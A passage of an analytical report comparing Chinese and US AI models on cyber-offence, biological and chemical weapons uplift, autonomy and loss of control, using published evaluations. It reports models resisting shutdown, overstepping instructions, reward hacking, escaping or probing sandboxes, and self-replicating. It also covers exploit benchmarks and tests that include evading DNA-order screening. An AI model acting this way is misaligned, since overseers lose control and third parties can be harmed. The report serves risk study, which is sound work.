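where p is the chance of getting through one step. A model that succeeds 99% of the time at each step will finish about 72% of its attacks. A model that succeeds 93% of the time will finish about 10%. These results are close to the seven in ten and one in ten that the institutes observed, yet the two models differ by only six percentage points at each step. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again, so the true figures will be different, but the same thing happens in any long task.

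A modest improvement could therefore turn a model that rarely finishes an attack into one that usually does. A defender who sees a model succeed one time in ten and expects to have years before the attack becomes reliable may be badly mistaken.

Which measure to use depends on the attacker. Someone with one chance to break into a closely monitored network needs a reliable model, while a criminal who attacks thousands of small companies can use one that usually fails. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Partial scores are more relevant for a skilled hacker, who may not need the model to finish because they can take over where it gets stuck.

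### GLM-5.3 and the models after it

GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is the Chinese model that has come closest to the American ones in published tests. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from further training. The company also reports that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected and that exploitation scores more than doubled.

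Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives more detail on the timed test, in which models develop as many attacks as they can. After two hours, GLM-5.3 had completed 105 tasks and Mythos 5 181. In the next four hours, GLM-5.3 completed another 25 and Mythos 5 another 66. Mythos 5 also gained more from extra time on the simulated networks. These are Z.ai's own figures, but a company has little reason to invent results that make its product look worse than a rival's.

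Anthropic published its own tests in September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. This difference is too small to show that either model is better. On a separate Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

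Anthropic's researchers also tested GLM-5.3 on current software. In one session, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The session lasted about a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40.

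This is better evidence of danger than a benchmark score, because the flaws were real and nobody knew about the ones in the browser. But it doesn't show how much Anthropic's researchers contributed. They know where to look and can recognise a promising result, so a novice might not have got as far in the same hour.

CAISI, which has no commercial stake in the comparison, reached a similar result. According to Kumari, it judged on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and about four months behind the American frontier. The comparison included American models that only vetted customers can use, so the lag behind publicly available American models would be shorter.

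GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview. At least one open model has therefore repeated April's jump in exploit development, and it did so near the early end of the period that UK AISI's lag estimate implied.

GLM-5.3 did less well in Irregular's tests of longer attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes 13 scenarios, based on real incidents, in which the model has to choose its own route through a simulated network and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, up from the one scenario Kimi K3 completed in August, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

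American models did far better in similar assessments. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, and Realtid reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12. The scenarios differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but only a very uneven choice of scenarios would explain such a large difference. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. This suggests a lag of up to eight months for long attacks, about twice CAISI's estimate for hacking as a whole.

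Irregular also found a problem with testing bug-finding by planting flaws in open-source code. When it gave GLM-5.3 such a test, the model used code memorized from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model could presumably spot a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original it had memorized. This wouldn't help it find an unknown flaw in real software, because the memorized code would contain the same flaw. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when instructed not to.

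Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3's scores are more inflated than theirs. But it is a reason to be careful with claims of parity based on finding bugs. SecureWorld's report that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos relied on bug-detection tests by the security firm Semgrep, and Z.ai's strongest claim for GLM-5.3 also concerned detection. In June the Chinese security company 360 said its Tulongfeng system had reached the level of Mythos by combining AI models with security data and automated tools. CNA notes that nobody had independently verified the claim.

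Chinese developers may be deliberately making their newer models worse at hacking. In November, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported that Moonshot had reduced the offensive ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and that Tencent had done the same with Hy4. Alibaba also scaled down the offensive ability of its latest flagship Qwen model and kept the model's weights private. The changes followed a draft rule from China's Ministry of Commerce that would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks.

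If these reductions work, the next few Chinese releases could make the gap look wider even though Chinese developers know as much about hacking as before. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, thinks removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but says no method can eliminate the risk. Attackers can also keep using GLM-5.3, which remains as capable as it was in August.

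### Whether Chinese models have reached OpenAI's High level

GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High out of caution, so nobody can rule out High for GLM-5.2 either. But GLM-5.2 also matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex as more cautious than Anthropic's approach to its then-latest model, which relied on monitoring for misuse and blocking malicious traffic. The precautions that GLM-5.2's results seem to call for therefore depend partly on which American company one takes as the guide.

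The later results strengthen the case for a High rating. A model can qualify by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack from them with less than an hour of human attention. This evidence is fairly direct and doesn't depend on OpenAI's rating of another model.

The other way to reach High is to automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and the evidence that the Chinese models can do this is weaker. Kimi K3 completed one in ten attacks on a simulated network with no defenders. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, also in simulation. Neither result shows what would happen against a company that was watching for intruders.

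No published test puts a Chinese model at Critical, the level OpenAI assigned to GPT-6 Astra in September. GLM-5.3's browser attack and the flaws it found in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and network devices are steps toward that level. But the researchers were involved, and these few successes fall well short of unaided attacks on many hardened critical systems. These results suggest that the best Chinese model had reached High by August 2026, one level below the leading American model.

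### Evidence from real attacks

Attackers use Chinese models. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The attack on South Korean banks and other financial institutions also reportedly involved a DeepSeek model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak.

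DeepSeek's name comes up in these attacks even though V4-Pro was clearly weaker than GLM-5.2 in the British tests. Attackers probably use DeepSeek's models because they are cheap and well known, and because anyone can run them privately. An attacker who sends thousands of fraudulent emails or scans the internet for old, unpatched software doesn't need the best model available.

The most informative test on live systems was a legal hacking contest. Metz, in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, describes how participants in the three-month HackerOne contest looked for flaws in the networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. The security company Tenzai won using Z.ai's models; Claude and GPT were also used in the contest. The result shows that a Chinese model can be good enough to win against strong competition on real networks, but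 not that Z.ai's models are better than Claude or GPT, since Tenzai's staff and software may have made the difference.

We can't tell from reports of real attacks which country's models are more dangerous. American developers can report the misuse they find on their own services, but investigators usually learn that an attacker used a downloaded model only if the attacker leaves traces. The known cases therefore probably understate how often criminals use open-weight Chinese models. They also rarely show what the attacker could have done without a model, which would take something like an uplift study to measure.

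## How the systems compare in biological and chemical weapons capability

Testers can't measure how much a model helps with a biological weapon by having someone build one, so they use substitute tests. Comparisons across countries mostly use the cheapest kind, written questions. The best Chinese open-weight models now score higher than human experts on these questions and at least as high as the American open-weight models. There is much less evidence comparing them with the leading closed American models, and trials with real people suggest that models help much less in practice than their high written scores would imply.

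### From exam questions to the laboratory

The cheap tests used as stand-ins for weapons capability are generally remote from a real weapon, and the expensive ones are somewhat closer.

| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model knows relevant science | Whether anyone could turn the answers into a plan |
| Protocol troubleshooting | Whether the model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure | Whether a user would know what to ask, or could carry out the fix |
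| Design tasks for AI agents | Whether the model can finish a computer-based step by itself | Whether the design would work with real materials |
| Planning trials | Whether people write better plans with the model | Whether they could follow those plans |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people get further at the bench with the model | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and the weapon itself |

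On the more basic tests, a low score is more informative than a high one. If testers have drawn out all the model can do and it still doesn't know basic virology, it can't guide anyone through the work, but a model with that knowledge may still be of little use to someone who can't keep cells alive. Troubleshooting is a better proxy for practical help than recall because experiments often fail at first, and a beginner with no supervisor may never learn why. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that a model's troubleshooting skill could significantly lower the technical barriers for people attempting complex biological weapons.

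### The comparisons from 2025

In 2024, a model beat PhD-level biologists on UK AISI's private biology questions for the first time. By the third quarter of 2025, some models had also beaten experts on more advanced tasks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a summary of Concordia AI's first report. Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols, and two, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better at planning experiments that copy and join DNA. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, GPT-5 scored highest at 71.5, below the human score of 79.

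All the leaders named in the summary are American. Biology was also the only area where Concordia found open-weight models behind closed ones, so Chinese models probably trailed US models there in 2025. In chemistry, by contrast, scores on WMDP-Chem, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, had risen only slightly over the year and varied little between models.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 analysis could not rule out yellow-zone risk in biology and chemistry for most of the 18 models it tested. It is a weaker basis for comparing the two countries because it left out more capable American models that were already available, such as Opus 4 and o3. The closed American models it tested were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet, while the Chinese models included R1-0528, DeepSeek's latest reasoning model and one of China's best at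 the time.

The laboratory rated the models less worrying in protocol troubleshooting than in hazardous biological knowledge. But its knowledge tests also counted how often a model refused to answer, so its knowledge ratings reflect safeguards as well as capability. The February 2026 update of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers five risk areas, none of which is biology or chemistry.

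### Newer Chinese models

The fullest set of 2026 results comes from Reflection AI, an American competitor. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 others, including eight from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. The four knowledge tests in the table come from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Reflection AI ran each test three times, with every model at its highest reasoning effort. Scores are the percentage of answers marked correct.

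| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Best Chinese model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33 | Kimi K3: 59.3 | 48.5 |
| World-Class Biology (research problems) | 96 | 14 | Kimi K3: 47.9 | 37.9 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (questions without images) | 107 | 21.1 | GLM-5.2: 56.4 | 52 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31 | GLM-5.2: 60.7 | 61 |

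A Chinese model led on three of the four tests and was less than a point behind on the fourth. The best Chinese model varied by subject. Kimi K3 was ahead in general biology but scored 50.5% in virology, slightly below Beam and about six points below GLM-5.2.

The models' lead over the experts looks enormous, but the marking exaggerates it. All the tests except World-Class Biology list several statements per question, and a model or person gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. Suppose that each question has five statements and that someone judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The expected score is then

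score = p⁵

A score of 61% corresponds to judging about 91% of individual statements correctly, and a score of 31% to about 79%. An AI system that scores about twice as high as a specialist may therefore be misjudging a bit less than half as many statements.

Reflection AI tested chemistry knowledge with WMDP-Chem, which has 408 questions with four options each. GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, GLM-5.2 77.5%, Kimi K3 77% and Beam 62.4%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the gaps between scores are smaller than the gaps in knowledge. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, GLM-5.3 knew about 71% of the answers and Beam about 50%, a gap of 21 points instead of 16. The test also didn't let the models reason before choosing an option, so the scores probably understate what they can do.

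GLM-5.3's chemistry score is less than one point higher than its predecessor's, although Z.ai reports that its exploitation scores more than doubled. A sudden improvement in hacking is therefore poor evidence of a similar improvement in chemistry.

None of the 13 models was a closed American one, so these results put Chinese developers at or near the front of the open-weight field but don't show how far they are from the overall frontier. The best available indication of that gap comes from tests by the non-profit SaferAI. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. That fits the lag in general capability, but the report is third-hand and combines the cyber and biology results.

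### Why similar scores may not mean equal ability

On the 100-question Human Pathogen test, five models from five developers scored between 60% and 61%, a difference of at most one question. The five may be equally capable, but these scores alone don't establish that.

They may also have reached the test's ceiling, which can be well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or have disputed answers. If the answer key were wrong for 40 of 100 questions, a model that understood the subject perfectly would score about 60%, and so would a slightly weaker one that knew the answers to the other 60. Nothing in the report shows that this test has such faults, and the models may instead have learned from similar texts and missed the same things. Giving the test to a much stronger model would be a good check. If that model also scored 61%, the test would be a poor way to compare leading models.

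Reflection AI ran two tests of AI agents from SecureBio's ABC-Bench, both using ten DNA sequences. Nearly all the models did about equally well on the first, which was too easy to reveal the differences that appeared in the second. In the first, the model designs DNA fragments that a laboratory could later join together. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a model called Inkling 1T succeeded in every attempt, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten cases at least once. In the second, the model tries to get around the safety screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Kimi K3 averaged 46.2%, Beam 27.9% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 25.1%.

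Beam's result on the second test also depended on how Reflection AI scored it. Beam ranked 11th on its average score, but fifth, with 51.6%, when only the best of three attempts counted. An attacker can also try repeatedly, but that helps only someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one, which a novice often can't.

These tests were entirely digital. Nobody ordered or made any DNA, so the scores don't show that a supplier would have accepted the orders or that the designs would have worked. The scores on the screening test and World-Class Biology may also be biased, because Reflection AI had them marked by a jury of three AI models that were themselves being tested, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Kimi K3 came first on both tests, and Kimi K2.6 might have favoured its style because the two models are from the same family. But Kimi K3 also led the molecular biology test, which was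 marked against a fixed answer key, so favouritism is unlikely to fully explain its results.

### How often the models refuse

The two countries' models differ more clearly in their safeguards. Reflection AI gave the 13 models 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse under SecureBio's policy for general users. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. The other ten models, including all eight Chinese models mentioned above and the American model Nemotron, each refused at most 35.9%.

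Every model, including the stricter ones, answered at least 97% of a separate set of 144 harmless biology questions. A model can therefore refuse harmful questions more often and still be useful to biologists, at least for single questions as clear-cut as these.

Concordia had found weak refusals across the industry a year earlier:

| Refusal test, third quarter of 2025 | Models that refused over 80% of harmful requests | Models with the weakest refusals |
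|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval (biology) | 40% | 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench (biology) | 15% | 35% refused fewer than a fifth |
| SOSBench (chemistry) | 30% | 25% refused fewer than two-fifths |

Refusal rates vary so much between the two biology tests that a model's rate means little unless the test is named. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models but fewer than other Chinese models, which is consistent with Reflection AI's finding.

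### A planning trial with Kimi K3

Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 people who had no science or engineering background and at most an undergraduate education. It gave half of them Beam and half Kimi K3, and hid which model each person had. Participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus, using only the assigned model. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria, which made up four-fifths of the score. The other fifth depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages in order.

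Eight of the ten participants with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. The average score was 6.6 for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. If the two models were equally helpful, at least two of the three participants who scored above zero would still be in the Kimi K3 group half the time.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The zeros support this for the typical participant. A group with no AI could not have scored below zero, so Kimi K3 can't have raised the average in this sample by more than 6.6 points. But ten people are too few to say much about exceptional users, who matter most once anyone can download the model. The person who scored 56 may have been unusually able, persistent or lucky. If one novice in ten could get that far, the average would understate the danger.

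The company also has an interest in the result. It wants to publish Beam's weights, and a finding that Beam is no more helpful than an available Chinese model supports doing so.

### What happened in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The trial, the largest of its kind, ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models ran without their safety classifiers.

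The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the target. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
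|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, AI made no detectable difference, but so few people in either group finished that the trial can't rule out an effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI either hindering people or helping them considerably.

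The finer measures favour AI modestly. People with AI grew cells about six days sooner than people without it, and for 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people with AI reached the stage. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the UK AI Security Institute's planning study, AI multiplied the odds of writing a feasible plan by 4.7. The studies differ in many ways, but we would expect AI to help more with plans than with bench work if much of the difficulty lies in the bench work.

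The researchers' records suggest several reasons why models that outscore experts on benchmarks were so little help. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, so although people with AI ordered materials sooner, they were no more likely to order the right ones. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

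The heaviest users of AI did no better than the others at growing cells. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial included no Chinese models, but its result is relevant to the gap between the countries. If the best American models of 2025 helped novices too little for a trial of 153 people to detect, the difference between two models released a few months apart would be even harder to detect. A ten-point lead on a biology exam may hardly matter to a novice in the lab, but it could matter much more to a trained scientist, who can check the answers and already has the manual skills.

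The result may also be out of date. The participants used mid-2025 models with no special tools, and the researchers warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate. However, participants did not have to do some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one process.

Some specialists doubt that hands-on skill is much of a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments give too much weight to the need for tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn from a teacher. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also think inadequate benchmarks have created a false sense of security.

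Hong's trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. But few completed the whole sequence, and the assembly task went badly partly because the models' answers were wrong. Newer models may well avoid some of those errors, which would make the trial less reassuring. The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can teach himself dangerous chemistry, but we can't infer from one success how many others tried and failed, and making an explosive is a different task from growing a virus.

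### Whether Chinese models have reached a US threshold

The American developer Reflection AI has its own risk thresholds but applied them only to Beam. It rated Beam "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons, meaning the model does not materially add to the threat compared with similar open-weight models. This rating does not show whether the Chinese models are safe, because they are part of the baseline. If Kimi K3 were already dangerous, Beam could be equally dangerous and still count as Limited. The approach also lets risk build up, since each new open-weight model raises the baseline for the next.

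OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds are absolute levels of capability, and the Kimi K3 trial doesn't show whether the model has reached either. OpenAI's threshold depends on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, but the trial had no group working without AI. Anthropic's threshold concerns people with basic technical training, whom Reflection AI excluded from the trial.

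The case for caution rests on inference, as it did for GLM-5.2 in hacking. If SaferAI is right that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was only a few months behind the American frontier in biology, it is probably at least as capable as many of the 2025 models whose developers could not rule out that they help novices, and the same doubt applies to it. But Hong's trial, which used some of those American models with their classifiers off, illustrates that being unable to rule out such help is far from showing that a model provides it.

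The evidence is even weaker for the upper thresholds, Critical and CB-2, which concern new kinds of weapon, because most of the tests above cover established laboratory methods. World-Class Biology comes closest to original research. Kimi K3 answered just under half of its questions correctly, far above the human reference of 14%, but the test involves explaining experimental results, which is much easier than inventing a pathogen that works.

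## How the systems compare in autonomy, AI research and loss of control

People could lose control of an AI system even if nobody intended to do harm with it. The system would need both the ability to work for a long time without human help and a tendency to do things its operators had forbidden, or would have forbidden if they had thought of them. Discussions often don't separate the ability from the tendency, so a model that disobeys in a test can seem close to escaping even if it can't work alone for long.

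Testers measure ability by giving a model a long job, such as a software project or an AI research problem, and checking whether it finishes alone. They measure tendency by putting the model in a situation where ignoring a limit would help it finish, and counting how often it does so. AI research is mainly a question of ability, since even a perfectly obedient model could make other dangers arrive sooner if it sped up research.

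### How long a task the models can complete

The best-known measure of ability is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert takes. This is not how long the model can run unsupervised, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic marking, which makes them tidier than most real work.

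The calculation resembles CAISI's item response theory, except that human working time stands in for difficulty:

P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR measured several Chinese models on the first version of its test suite, which it used until late 2025. The table pairs each Chinese model with the earliest US model that had about the same horizon on that suite.

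| Chinese model | Released | 50% horizon | Matching US model | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 minutes | GPT-4: 5 minutes | March 2023 | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version: 19 minutes | June 2024 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 32 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version: 30 minutes | October 2024 | 7 months |
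| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 56 minutes | February 2025 | 8½ months |

From DeepSeek-V3 onwards, the lags are close to the seven-month average on Epoch AI's index. The pace of US progress gives a rough check on the last lag, Kimi K2 Thinking's. In its January update of the method, METR (2026) reports that horizons on the first suite had doubled every 165 days since 2023, or every 109 days counting only from 2024. GPT-5 reached 138 minutes in August 2025, which is log₂(138/58), or about 1.25, doublings above Kimi's 58 minutes. At METR's rates, that increase takes 136 to 207 days. US models would therefore have reached Kimi's level between January and March 2025, seven and a half to ten months before Kimi K2 Thinking came out.

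A system's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so it can still complete some tasks beyond its horizon. Kimi K2 Thinking had an 80% chance of completing 12-minute tasks, and GPT-5 had the same chance with 27-minute tasks. If we fit the curve to these figures, Kimi should complete about 22% of four-hour tasks and GPT-5 about 38%. GPT-5 would therefore succeed less than twice as often on four-hour tasks, although its horizon was 2.4 times as long.

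The estimates are also imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 28 to 94 minutes. That interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so a comparison of two models on the same tasks should be more reliable than its width implies. But the choice of tasks clearly affects the estimates. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), which used an earlier set of 83 tasks, gave DeepSeek-V3 a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 18. Kimi K2 Thinking's score could also be too low if Novita AI, the outside company that hosted the model for the test, configured it badly.

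METR's list of updates, which runs to May 2026, includes no Chinese model after Kimi K2 Thinking. METR has since moved to a second suite with more long tasks, on which Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours and an early version of Mythos Preview at least 16. The difference between those figures and Kimi's 58 minutes is a misleading measure of the national gap, because Kimi is months older and was tested on a different suite.

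CAISI found GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, whose horizon on the second suite is about six and a half hours. As a rough guess, GLM-5.2's horizon would be similar if general ability carried over to long tasks. Ability might not carry over, since GLM-5.2 did worse on the British network tests than on short tasks.

Even a new measurement might not settle the matter, because the best US models are close to the limit of what the task suite can measure. METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable, and it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks, relying on estimates for the rest. METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

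DeepSeek's own figures suggest no lag in long coding work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's technical report on that model, gives it 74.2% on the Deep-SWE coding benchmark, compared with 74.0% for Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be right, but the company's figures for V4 Pro had also implied a much shorter lag than the eight months CAISI found. One benchmark run by the developer is not enough to overturn the independent results.

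### AI research and self-replication

The Chinese models that METR has directly tested on AI research are now several generations old. DeepSeek-V3 performed at the 24th percentile of human experts, and METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put R1, the reasoning model that followed, at the 28th. METR found R1 only marginally better than V3 overall and about level with the US frontier of September 2024.

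US developers have since described much larger effects. Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI research, counting the progress it expects from future models. Chinese developers have mostly described ambitions. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, reports in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the company is aiming for superintelligence and for AI that improves itself. That aim doesn't show how much Z.ai's models contribute to the company's research today.

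For the risk area it calls "uncontrolled AI R&D", Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 analysis mostly tests how models tend to behave, rather than how well they can do AI research. One test checks whether a model pretends to share its developer's goals. Another examines whether agents that store memories and build their own tools pick up unsafe habits, which the laboratory calls "misevolution". It found that reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task as intended, and the reuse of unsafe tools both persisted at "non-negligible levels", and that safety reminders gave only superficial protection. A third test followed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that taking part might not make them less safe.

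The laboratory's self-replication test is closer to a test of ability, because it measures whether a model can set up a complete working copy of itself on another machine without supervision. A few reasoning models scored in the yellow zone in 2025, and the 2026 version added a scenario in which the model faces repeated threats of termination. The threat makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that doesn't copy itself may be unable to or may not try.

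The analysis drew on 13 models. Eight were Chinese, including GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-max, but none were from DeepSeek. The five American models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not Claude Opus 4.5, which was stronger and already available.

Self-replication could also be easier for a leading Chinese model than for an equally skilled closed American one. The weights of most leading Chinese models are already public, so a runaway copy would mainly need computers to run on. A closed American model would first have to get hold of its own weights, which its developer guards.

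### How often a model resists shutdown

The most detailed public evidence on a recent Chinese model's tendencies comes from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety firm. In October 2026, it ran 34 evaluations of whether DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that, when warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown.

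The model was equally able to disable the software in both cases and only the instruction changed, so a rate that fell from 39% to 2% can't measure its capability. The most likely explanation is that the model put finishing its job first unless told that shutdown mattered more. This is less worrying than routine defiance of direct orders, but operators can't anticipate every order they will need to give. Explicit instructions didn't always work either. In one long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere with it.

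V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. It often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated, so it may behave differently in normal use.

Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* quotes Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, as saying that the aim was to highlight problems common to large models, not just DeepSeek's. It also reports that V4.1 approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Li's view is plausible, but without an American model's rate on the same shutdown test, the 39% doesn't show how the two countries compare.

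There is a more general reason not to infer capability from misbehaviour:

chance of an incident = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

If Model A tried to escape its sandbox in 40% of tasks and succeeded in 5% of those attempts, while Model B tried in 4% of tasks and succeeded in half of its attempts, each would escape in 2% of tasks. A test that counted only attempts would make A look ten times as dangerous, although B would be far better at escaping. Weaker models may misbehave more often because they face more tasks that they can't finish honestly.

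### What Chinese developers say about reward hacking

Colville reviewed what Chinese developers' technical papers from 2026 disclose about reward hacking. OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main reason its agents escaped a secure sandbox and broke into Hugging Face.

| Developer | What it reported |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub despite a block, tried to forge system instructions, and brought down internal systems |
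| Z.ai and Xiaomi | Agents used the network access they had to look for answers outside the test |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 attempted to leave its sandbox to get answers |
| MiniMax | Its models cheated on mathematical proofs and in chatbot training; it did not mention sandboxes |

DeepSeek looks worst in this table partly because it disclosed the most. Moonshot did not mention agents leaving the sandbox to find answers, but its Kimi K3 went straight to GitHub when the American start-up Frontier Security tested it in a misconfigured sandbox in August.

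Alibaba's September paper comes closest to a comparison between countries. Alibaba tested Qwen3.8 against models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tried to leave the sandbox most often. However, the study counted attempts without checking whether they succeeded, and Alibaba competes with Z.ai. An earlier paper from Alibaba's Qwen team calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". If so, we should expect it in any model trained this way, from any country.

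None of the papers describes a model breaking through a properly secured sandbox or causing a security incident at another organisation, and Colville knows of no outside tester who has shown a Chinese model doing either. OpenAI's agents did both. Chinese models may be less able to do these things, which would fit their weaker results in long simulated attacks. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence of this, because Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, not the public.

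### What METR saw inside four US companies

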